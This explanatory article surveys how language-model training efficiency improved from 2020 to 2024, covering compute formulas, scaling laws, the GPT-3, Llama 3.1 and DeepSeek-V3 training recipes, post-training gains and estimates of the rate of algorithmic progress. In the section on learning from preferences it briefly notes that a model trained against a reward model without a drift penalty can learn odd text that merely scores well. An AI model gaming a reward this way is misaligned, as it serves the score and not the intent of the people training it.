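# How fast machine-learning training methods improved from 2020 to 2024, and how quickly research results go out of date

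## What training efficiency is and how its progress is expressed

Training efficiency describes how much computation a developer needs to train a model to a given level of ability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the computation, efficiency has doubled. By most estimates, the computation needed to train a language model to a fixed level fell several-fold a year between 2020 and 2024, thanks to better model designs, training procedures and data. The estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Fast progress also means that studies of how to train models, or of how trained models behave, can soon go out of date, because developers quickly replace the methods and models they describe.

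### A training run in numbers

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The function contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program feeds text through the model, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The long first stage of training is called pretraining, and the shorter stages that follow, such as training on human preferences, are called post-training.

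The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the model's loss is the average over many tokens. A loss of zero would mean perfect prediction, and a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the right token. The value depends on how the text is split into tokens, so two losses are comparable only on the same text, split the same way.

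Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the run. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication. Nobody has to count the operations one by one, because a simple approximation comes close:

C = 6ND

Training compute, C, is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains the factor of 6. To produce a prediction, the computer performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, which makes 2N operations. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is 6N operations per token, or 6ND for all D tokens. The approximation leaves out some smaller terms, such as the part of the compute that grows with the length of text the model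 handles at once.

For GPT-3, the formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. For Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, it gives 5.0 × 10^23, about an eighth below DeepMind's own figure of 5.76 × 10^23. An error of this size hardly matters because the disputed quantities in this field differ by factors of three or ten.

### From compute to loss

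The same compute can go into a large model that sees little text or a small model that sees a lot, and the resulting losses differ. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to these choices. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted their losses with this one:

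L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because natural text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the penalty for the model's finite size, and it shrinks as parameters are added. B/D^b is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text, and it shrinks as tokens are added. A, B, a and b are fitted constants. Because a and b are well below 1, each further reduction takes more parameters or tokens than the one before. With an exponent of about 0.35, halving a penalty takes roughly seven times as many.

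Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to 240 data points that they recovered from a published chart, and arrived at

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With Gopher's numbers, the size penalty is 0.050 and the data penalty is 0.132, for a loss of about 2.00. Chinchilla, which DeepMind developed using about the same compute, has only 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its penalties are 0.081 and 0.075, for a loss of about 1.97. These figures are more illustrative than exact, since B alone has a standard error of about 1,290. But they show a simple efficiency gain, in which the same kind of model reaches a lower loss with nearly the same compute, divided differently between model size and data. Small differences in loss can go with large differences in ability. Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage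 points above Gopher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

### Chips, spending and methods

Models also improve for reasons unrelated to efficiency in this sense. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two steps between spending and performance. The price and speed of chips determine how many operations a developer gets per dollar, and methods and data determine how much performance those operations produce. A fall in the cost of training can come from either step or both. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet collection of photographs cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, but those prices alone don't show how much of the saving came from cheaper chips and how much from better methods. Counting FLOP instead of dollars removes the effect of chips from the comparison.

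Chips and spending determine how much compute a training run gets. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and their inputs, reports in its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) that the training compute of frontier language models (the most capable of their date) has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold. Chip performance per dollar has risen about 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, so spending and cheaper computation roughly account for the growth in compute, although the periods do not quite match. In another analysis, which starts in 2018, Epoch AI attributed the growth to faster chips (a factor of 1.41 a year), more chips (1.69) and longer training runs (1.53).

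None of those figures measure improvements in methods and data, which let the same number of operations achieve more. Researchers usually call these improvements algorithmic progress, but the name is too narrow, because cleaner or better-chosen training text also saves compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a page that collects its work on the subject, counts algorithms, data quality and training techniques together.

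### Putting a number on better methods

Benchmarks do not give a common unit for measuring improvements, since five points on a mathematics test and five points on a reading test may reflect very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert every improvement into training compute. They compare the performance of the old and new methods at the same training compute C, then estimate the compute C' that the old method would have needed to match the new one. The compute-equivalent gain is C'/C, so if the old method would have needed five times the compute, the gain is 5.

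Researchers seldom have an old model of exactly the right size for comparison, so they settle for a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, received extra training in using tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3 on several tests, and GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much compute, so Davidson and colleagues put the gain on those tests above 20. This does not mean the method is as useful in general as 20 times the compute, because a larger training run tends to improve a model on all kinds of tasks, whereas a calculator helps with arithmetic.

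A single number is also accurate only if the gain is the same for small and large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) instead defines the gain as a function of compute, f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. Any quoted multiplier is then the value of f at one size of run. If f changes with C, the gain is scale-dependent, and a multiplier measured in a small experiment may not hold for a frontier model.

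Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods and data since a reference year. A run of 10^24 FLOP with methods eight times as efficient as those of the reference year has an effective compute of 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The reference year has to be stated because the same run has a different effective compute relative to a different year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the parameter count N and dataset size D in the scaling law with "effective" parameters and "effective" data, which grow exponentially over time even if the real model and dataset stay the same size. Since compute is proportional to N times D, the two growth rates add. If better methods doubled effective parameters and effective data every 16 months each, effective compute would double every 8 months.

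That doubling time, turned round, is the halving time: the time in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls by half. Some authors quote halving times and others quote yearly factors. For a halving time of h months, the conversion is

factor per year = 2^(12/h)

| Halving time | Yearly factor | What a run of 10^24 FLOP needs two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7× | 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP |
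| 8 months | 2.8× | 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 3 months | 16× | 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP |
| 2 months | 64× | 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP |

In the second row, which is close to the estimate of Ho and colleagues for 2012 to 2023, the requirement halves every eight months. Over two years it halves three times, from 10^24 to 1.25 × 10^23. Converting between yearly factors and halving times can show that figures that look unrelated are close. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares published rates of about threefold and fourfold a year, which correspond to halving times of seven and a half and six months, with the eight-month estimate, and finds them almost the same. The conversion can also show that a modest-looking difference is large. If the halving time is two months instead of three, the yearly factor is four times as big.

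The yearly growth factor for effective compute is the growth factor for physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better training methods. If physical compute grew fivefold a year and the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight months, effective compute would grow about fourteenfold a year.

### Cheaper old abilities and better new models

Progress in training efficiency can refer to how much less compute it takes to match an earlier model's ability, or to how much better a model developers can train with the same compute. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of ability, while the performance effect raises the level that every developer can reach, including the richest.

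If better methods save the same proportion of compute at every size of run, one number describes the gain whether it is used to save compute or to train a better model, although it may sound very different in the two cases. An eightfold gain means that a run like Chinchilla's would need an eighth of the compute for the same loss. With Chinchilla's original compute, and with size and data in balance, the same gain would lower the loss from about 1.97 to about 1.93 under the refitted formula.

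Distillation is the training of a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI points out in its *Gradient Updates* newsletter that it reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but does not give a developer higher capabilities than its largest model already has. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, an earlier language model from Google, for about 3% of the compute used to train BERT. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold by the usual count, which leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. A rate that includes distilled models may therefore be a fair measure of how fast the compute needed for existing capabilities falls, but a poor measure of how fast the frontier would advance if compute stayed constant.

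### What it means for a result to be out of date

A research result can go out of date because it was false. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues first published for their scaling law implied that a developer should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, but they had used 20 for Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a fitting program that had stopped too early, and their corrected fit gives about 20. The correction changed the constants but kept the form of the law, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) still describes the fitting approach as widely used.

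More often a result holds, but under narrower conditions than readers assumed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the figure of 20 tokens per parameter, for example, is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. The original experiments did not address the case where a developer expects heavy use of the finished model. That developer has good reason to train a smaller model on far more text, because a smaller model takes less compute each time it runs.

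A result can also remain true of a system that nobody uses any more. In 2012 the best language models were recurrent networks, an older design that struggled to form coherent sentences, according to Epoch AI's summary of the work by Ho and colleagues. A careful measurement of their errors is still accurate, but it is informative about a current model only if the cause of those errors carried over into the new design. The old measurement isn't enough to determine whether it did.

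Statements about compute requirements go out of date at a predictable rate as training methods improve. "A model of this ability takes 10^24 FLOP to train" may be exactly right for the methods of its year, but if the compute required halves every eight months, the figure is eight times too high two years later.

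## How the training of language models changed from 2020 to 2024

The methods that reduced compute requirements are easiest to see in a complete training recipe, which consists of the model's design, data, settings and number format. Three technical reports give enough detail for a comparison. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes OpenAI's GPT-3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published five months later, describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

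| | GPT-3 | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of report | May 2020 | July 2024 | December 2024 |
| Total parameters | 174.6 billion | 405 billion | 671 billion |
| Parameters active for each token | 174.6 billion | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Tokens per total parameter | 1.7 | 39 | 22 |
| Tokens per active parameter | 1.7 | 39 | 400 |
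| Main number format | 16-bit | 16-bit (BF16) | 8-bit (FP8) |
| 6ND, counting active parameters | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

DeepSeek-V3 was trained with less than a tenth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. When DeepSeek tested both models after pretraining, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on MMLU (87.1% against 84.4%) and much higher on MATH, a set of competition problems (61.6% against 49.0%). It was slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, with a loss of 0.548 bits per byte against 0.542, a measure that allows comparison between models that split text differently. The size of the efficiency gain therefore depends on whether it is measured by loss or by mathematics. Neither comparison gives a reliable compute-equivalent gain, because the models were trained on different text and DeepSeek had raised the share of mathematics and code in its training data.

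Much of the saving comes from a mixture-of-experts design, which dates from 2017, so the gap does not measure five months of progress. Meta's team considered that design but chose a simpler one to keep training as stable as possible.

### More text for each parameter

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter, following the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, which Hoffmann and colleagues overturned in 2022. The refitted scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much compute this imbalance wasted. Under that law, GPT-3's limited size adds 0.059 to its predicted loss, and its limited data adds 0.132. A model with 40 billion parameters and 800 billion training tokens would have the same predicted loss but need only about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP to train, or 40% less compute. It would also take less than a quarter of the compute to run. The estimate assumes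 that the law, which describes DeepMind's models and text, also applies to OpenAI's.

Meta fitted its own scaling law by training models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters on compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and finding the best model size for each budget. Extrapolating to a budget 3,800 times larger than the largest tested gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what Meta used. Meta also found that the loss changes less around the optimum as budgets grow, so a large run can depart a little from the best ratio of parameters to tokens with almost no increase in loss. Meta trained its smaller Llama 3 models on far more tokens than the compute-optimal amount to get better models for the same running cost.

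### Mixture-of-experts layers

All three models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In a dense model such as GPT-3 or Llama 3.1 405B, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them.

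In DeepSeek-V3, each such layer has 256 experts to choose from, plus one that every token uses. A routing function compares the token's vector with a vector for each expert, picks the eight best matches and adds up their outputs, weighted by how well they matched. A token therefore uses about 5.5% of the model's parameters. If it used all 671 billion, 6ND would be 18 times as large. That factor overstates the reduction in compute, since a dense model of the same size would presumably perform better.

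If most tokens are routed to a few experts, the other experts learn little and their chips sit idle. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven use to the loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead slightly raises or lowers each expert's score, only for the purpose of selection, and adjusts this change after every training step according to how many tokens the expert received. In a test with a one-billion-parameter model, this lowered the loss from 2.258 to 2.253. A penalty that required balance only across a whole batch of text, and not within each sequence, did equally well, so the benefit seems to come more from the looser requirement than from the score adjustment itself.

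A FLOP count doesn't measure all the resources the design needs. The chips must hold all 671 billion parameters in memory and constantly send tokens to one another. DeepSeek's engineers found that communication would take about as long as calculation, so they wrote a scheduling system that does both at once.

Both 2024 models also use modified forms of attention that use less memory when the finished model runs. A model stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each earlier token. In Llama 3.1 405B, 128 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation) share eight sets of keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed vector and reconstructs the keys and values from it.

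### Positions, normalization and gates

Attention by itself does not account for word order. GPT-3 has a learned vector for each of the 2,048 positions in its context window, the stretch of text it can handle at once. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 instead use rotary position encoding (RoPE). Before attention compares two tokens' vectors, RoPE rotates each one by an angle that grows with the token's position. Only the difference between the two angles affects the comparison, and that difference depends on how far apart the tokens are.

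RoPE also makes it easier to lengthen the context window late in training. The compute for attention grows with the square of the text's length, so developers save a lot by using short sequences for most of the run. DeepSeek trained with a window of about 4,000 tokens and then extended it to 128,000 in two phases of 1,000 steps each. That took 119,000 GPU-hours out of 2.79 million. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip on which these models train.)

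Normalization keeps the numbers inside a network in a range where training works. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of a vector's entries and then divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm leaves out the subtraction and divides by the root mean square:

x_i / √(average of x²)

It takes slightly less computation and usually trains as well. With SwiGLU, the feed-forward network computes two sets of values from its input, puts one through a smooth function and multiplies the two together, so that one set acts as a gate on the other. This tends to lower the loss for the same number of parameters.

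These changes are small compared with the choice of model size and data. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) measured a combined gain of about 3.5-fold from LayerNorm, RoPE and FlashAttention (a faster way of computing attention) in a model with 165 million parameters.

### Faster arithmetic and less memory traffic

Storing numbers in fewer bits saves memory and time but makes them less exact. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with 16-bit numbers. Meta used BF16, another 16-bit format, which covers a wider range of magnitudes with less precision. DeepSeek used a version of FP8 that has only eight bits: one for the sign, four for the magnitude and three for the digits. This format can represent only eight values from 1 up to, but not including, 2.

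On DeepSeek's chips, FP8 doubles the theoretical speed of the main calculations compared with BF16. But a few unusually large numbers can stretch the scale so far that small ones round to zero, so DeepSeek's engineers gave each small block of numbers its own scale. They also kept sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the routing function, in higher precision. The chips kept only about 14 bits when adding up results, so the engineers moved the partial sums to 32-bit storage at regular intervals.

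In tests on two smaller models, over about a trillion tokens, the loss with 8-bit training stayed within 0.25% of the loss in a BF16 run. DeepSeek regards that difference as random variation. But for a model like Chinchilla, under the refitted formula, a 0.25% difference in loss is equivalent to nearly a fifth of the training compute. Doubling the training speed would more than make up for this, but a comparison based on FLOP alone would show the higher loss and miss the speedup, because an 8-bit multiplication and a 16-bit one each count as one operation.

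FlashAttention saves time and memory without reducing FLOP. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so a sequence of 8,192 tokens produces a table of up to 67 million scores for each attention head. The straightforward method writes this table to the chip's main memory and reads it back, which can take longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention calculates the scores in small blocks that fit in the chip's fastest memory, without ever storing the whole table. During training it recalculates some scores because that is faster than fetching them. The output is the same apart from rounding.

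### Learning-rate schedules

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. A high rate speeds up early training, and lowering it later lets the model settle. OpenAI raised GPT-3's rate over the first 375 million tokens, then lowered it along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. Meta used the same shape for Llama 3.1 405B, with a final phase in which the rate fell to zero while the model trained on the best text. DeepSeek held the rate constant until the model had processed 10 trillion tokens, then began to lower it.

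With a cosine curve, a developer has to decide the length of the run in advance, whereas a constant learning rate lets them extend the run or try several endings from one saved copy of the model. Meta used different endings to test datasets with little compute. It took a half-trained model of 8 billion parameters and lowered the learning rate to zero over 40 billion tokens, 30% of which came from the dataset being tested.

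Results from this kind of test do not always carry over to large models. When Meta added training problems from two mathematics benchmarks to the final phase of training, the 8-billion-parameter model's scores on those benchmarks rose by 24.0% and 6.4%, but the 405-billion-parameter model barely improved.

### Better web text

To train GPT-3, OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept 570 gigabytes. A simple classifier scored each document by how much it resembled curated text such as Wikipedia and books. OpenAI kept mostly high-scoring documents, removed near-duplicates and added the curated collections. It then trained GPT-3 on all of Wikipedia more than three times, but on less than half of the filtered web text.

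By 2024, developers were using language models to select training data. Meta had Llama 2 judge whether web pages met a written standard of quality, then trained a smaller model to imitate those judgments across the whole collection. The team also deleted lines that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. This removed good text along with menus and cookie warnings, but the team kept the rule because the resulting models did better. To choose the mixture of sources, they trained small models on several candidate mixtures and used the results to predict how a large model would perform on each. About half of the final mixture was general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English.

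Meta's team credits its gains over earlier Llama models mainly to better data and larger scale, and hardly at all to architecture. Llama 3 also has a better tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, but token counts don't show this improvement. An average token holds 3.94 characters of English in Llama 3, up from 3.17 in Llama 2, so the same number of tokens covers about 24% more English text.

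### Learning from preferences and from checkable answers

A model fresh from pretraining continues text; it does not reliably follow instructions. With InstructGPT, in 2022, OpenAI used human judgments to change that. People first wrote example answers for the model to imitate. Others then compared pairs of the model's answers, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. Its loss for each pair is

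−ln σ(r(w) − r(l))

Here r is the score, w the preferred answer, l the rejected one, and σ a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model so that its answers scored higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Without the penalty, a model can learn to produce odd text that happens to score well.

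Direct preference optimization (DPO), from 2023, skips the reinforcement learning and trains on the pairs directly. Its loss is

−ln σ(β × [ln(p(w)/q(w)) − ln(p(l)/q(l))])

where p is the probability that the model now gives an answer, q is the probability that a frozen copy from before this training gives it, and β controls how strongly the model may depart from that copy. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Meta's team compared DPO with the usual reinforcement-learning method for Llama 3 and found that it needed less compute and worked better. They still trained a reward model, but used it to select the best of 10 to 30 candidate answers as examples for further training.

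Human preferences are a weak guide when an answer is simply right or wrong. For mathematics and programming, a developer can check the result by rule, comparing a final answer with the known solution or running code against tests. DeepSeek used such rewards for DeepSeek-V3, along with a reward model for questions that no rule could settle. Its training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), takes several answers to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average:

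advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model produces eight answers, and two are correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable, with a limit on how much one step can change the model. Older methods estimate the expected reward with a separate network, often as large as the model itself. GRPO doesn't need that network, which saves compute and memory. But if all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

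OpenAI's o1, also from 2024, brought reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning into a widely used product. OpenAI trained it to work through a problem at length before answering, first with worked examples of reasoning and then with reinforcement learning.

### Claimed gains from post-training

Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques that developers apply after pretraining and found that most were worth more than five times the training compute on the relevant benchmarks. The extra training usually took less than 1% of the compute used in the original run. The gains varied widely by task: they estimated that InstructGPT's methods were worth more than 3,900 times the training compute for following instructions, but nothing on many language benchmarks. Some of the techniques with the largest gains also greatly increased the compute needed to run the model. One method for mathematics,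 which combined cleaner training data with a majority vote among many answers, was worth an estimated 2,000 times the training compute or more, but needed over 64 times the compute for each question. Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' published results and did not have much confidence in any single figure. Their review dates from 2023, so it does not cover GRPO or o1.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg made a similar estimate for reasoning models in August 2025, in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted a curve relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's earlier models to their benchmark scores, and used it to estimate the compute-equivalent gain of o1 over GPT-4o, the model it was probably based on. The gain was about 9 on a test of graduate-level science questions. Estimates across several benchmarks and pairs of models ranged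 from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

Only part of that tenfold gain comes from better training. Reasoning models also produce far more text before they answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens in its extended-thinking mode as without it. Ho and Berg attribute the gain about equally to training and to this extra thinking. If the two multiply, each accounts for roughly a factor of three. The user pays for the extra thinking tokens with every question.

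The pairing of models is partly guesswork, since OpenAI has not confirmed which model o1 started from. The curve also leaves out other improvements in training, which could make the estimate too low. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no benefit from reasoning. The largest gains were in subjects such as mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and benchmarks often cover such subjects.

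### What a count of FLOP misses

The formula 6ND covers only operations that contribute to the finished model. If the loss spikes and does not recover, the developer must return to an earlier saved copy and repeat part of the run. DeepSeek never had to do this with DeepSeek-V3. Meta saw few such spikes, but its training stopped 466 times in one 54-day period, mostly because of faulty hardware. On 16,000 GPUs, a single failed chip can halt the whole job. Software handled all but three of the stops without much human help, and training still ran more than 90% of the time. A method that saves 20% of FLOP might save nothing overall if it fails more often.

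FLOP is also only loosely related to chip time. Josephson compares the 2.79 million GPU-hours behind DeepSeek-V3 with 30.84 million for Llama 3.1 405B. Dividing each model's 6ND by its GPU-hours gives about 1.2 × 10^18 operations per hour for both. DeepSeek-V3 therefore used about one-eleventh of the chip time almost entirely because it needed fewer operations, even though FP8 should have made each one faster. The faster arithmetic probably offset the extra communication in a mixture-of-experts model and DeepSeek's weaker chips.

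Those GPU-hours also exclude all earlier research and test runs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the cost of the final run at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU-hour. Post-training accounts for only 5,000 of the 2.79 million hours, but DeepSeek used a model from its R1 series to write the reasoning examples for that stage, and the total does not include the compute used for R1.

A lower loss per FLOP also doesn't always mean a more useful model. DeepSeek-V3 was trained to predict the token after next as well as the next one. In a trial with a 229-billion-parameter model, this hardly changed the loss on ordinary text (0.657 bits per byte instead of 0.658), but the score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 44.5% to 53.7%. The MMLU score fell by about a point.

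### Methods since 2024

Meta dropped the dense design in its next generation of models. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters, almost as many as Llama 3.1 405B, but uses only 17 billion for each token. With about 22 trillion training tokens, its training compute by the 6ND formula is 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a seventeenth of the earlier model's.

Some developers have also replaced the optimizer, the procedure that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. GPT-3, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 all used Adam or its variant AdamW, which scale the change to each parameter separately. A newer optimizer, Muon, treats each table of parameters as a whole and keeps a few directions of change from dominating. An online forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, puts Muon's gain at about twofold and mentions a training run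 of 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. It also lists a new way to stretch scarce data, in which a language model rephrases good texts so that the model being trained doesn't have to see the same passages repeatedly. A forum comment is weak evidence for the size of either gain.

The balance between pretraining and post-training has also shifted toward post-training. Epoch AI found that GPT-5, from 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Reinforcement learning is probably the main source of improvement in the best reasoning models, according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*. But supervised training on examples can also produce strong reasoning, so a high benchmark score does not show how much compute went into post-training.

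## Estimating the rate from published models

Comparing training recipes shows where savings came from but gives no yearly rate, because the runs differ in size, data and purpose. To estimate a rate, researchers usually start from published results that give each model's size, the amount of text it was trained on, its release date and its performance. They then fit a formula that separates the effect of larger runs from that of later dates. This method needs no new training runs and covers many models. But nobody assigned compute or methods to those models at random, so the estimate depends heavily on how the formula separates the effects of size and date.

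The approach came from computer vision. In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a scaling law with a time trend to image classifiers and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every nine months. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* expresses this as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 2.5 (80% interval 1.8 to 6). Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributes about 45% of the progress in image classification to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data.

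### A scaling law with a date in it

Ho and colleagues did the same for text. They collected data on about 410 language models from 226 papers. For 231 of these models, published between 2012 and 2023, they had all the data needed for the fit: loss on a standard test text, publication date, parameter count and training dataset size. The test texts were the Penn Treebank and two collections of Wikipedia articles, which researchers have used long enough to compare old and new models. For the main analysis they kept at most three models per paper, which removed about 50 more.

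Their formula multiplies each penalty in the scaling law by a factor that shrinks with the publication year Y:

L = (A/N^a) × e^(−p(Y − Y0)) + (B/D^b) × e^(−q(Y − Y0))

Y0 is a reference year, and p and q measure how fast the two penalties shrink when model size and dataset size stay the same. A later date therefore has the same effect as a larger model or a larger dataset. The formula omits E, the loss of an ideal predictor, because the data were too noisy to determine it. Including E hardly changed the halving time.

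This was one of about 90 versions. Some gave each test text its own exponents, some let only parameters or only data become more efficient, and some let the exponents change over time. To compare them, Ho and colleagues left out one model, fitted each version to the rest, predicted the missing model's loss, and repeated this for every model. The version they chose accounts for about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. Versions with changing exponents did almost as well, so it is unclear whether better methods save the same proportion of compute for training runs of every size.

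### From coefficients to a halving time

Effective data has doubled when q(Y − Y0)/b reaches ln 2, so its doubling time is (b/q) × ln 2. For effective parameters it is (a/p) × ln 2. Since the two growth rates add, the doubling time for effective compute is

T_C = 1 / (1/T_N + 1/T_D)

where T_N and T_D are the doubling times for effective parameters and effective data. The fitted values are a = 0.068, p = 0.004, b = 0.040 and q = 0.036. They give 11.8 years for parameters and 0.77 years for data, which combine to 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues also refitted the formula to many random resamples of the data. The median was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. As a yearly factor, that is 2.7, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3.

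The fit cannot reliably separate gains from better use of data from gains from better use of parameters. The coefficients attribute nearly all the progress to data, but neither p nor q differs reliably from zero. Resamples that give a high p give a low q, and only the combined rate is stable. Anson Ho adds in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the gain from data to parameters.

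Several checks gave results close to the central figure. The ten best versions together gave a halving time of 7.8 months, and a version that allowed for differences in vocabulary size gave 8.0. A cruder method, which tracks how much compute later models needed to match the loss of one well-known model, gave more scattered results. The compute needed halved every 14.9 months when the target was Megatron-LM's loss, every 5.9 months for GPT-2's and every 6.9 months for Gopher's.

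In the version in the NeurIPS proceedings, Ho and colleagues kept the figure of eight months but widened the 90% interval to about 2 to 22 months. That corresponds to a yearly factor of 1.5 to 64. Over the four years from 2020 to 2024, a factor of 1.5 would cut a requirement of 10^24 FLOP to 2 × 10^23, while a factor of 64 would cut it to 6 × 10^16. The top of the range cannot plausibly have lasted that long, but the width shows how loosely the data constrain the rate. Ho attributes the wider interval to updated data. He also mentions a bug in the original code, which had little effect on the numbers.

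### What the eight-month figure leaves open

The estimated rate, compounded from 2014 to 2023, implies that better methods were worth about 22,000 times the compute. Ho and colleagues stress that this total is an extrapolation. They don't observe a gain of even 10,000 times in their data. Observing one directly would have required training a 2014 design with an enormous amount of compute. When Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to rebuild the total from small experiments, two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run made up 88% of their extrapolated gain, measured in logarithms.

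The estimate also gives no separate rate for 2020 to 2024, because the data stop in 2023 and the method cannot isolate the rate over short periods. Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate changed at the start of various years from 2016 to 2020. Only 2017 showed a pronounced difference, but the test was too weak to rule out smaller changes in other years. Applying the eight-month figure to 2020–2024 therefore means using an average from a longer period that includes the switch from recurrent networks to transformers. Ho and colleagues estimate that this switch alone was equivalent to about 7 times the compute (interval 3 to 46), or nearly two years of progress.

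The formula also does not separate better methods from better data. It includes the dataset's size but not its quality, so cleaner text looks the same as an algorithm that learns more from each token. Longer context windows add to the uncertainty, since a model predicts a token more easily when it can see more of the preceding text. By a rough calculation, the yearly reduction in loss from longer windows may have been 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from all algorithmic progress.

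Ho and colleagues divided the credit between larger runs and better methods using Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders of adding the factors. Larger models and datasets received 60% to 95% of the credit, depending on the models compared. Better methods accounted for 41% of the gain between a 2012 recurrent network and an improved one from 2016, but only 7% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3. Methods' share fell as spending on compute rose steeply, but the fit shows no slowdown in their improvement after 2018.

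### When labs choose their own compute

The formula treats all models from the same year as equally efficient, whether they come from a leading company or a university group. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this can bias the estimated rate, because labs decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments.

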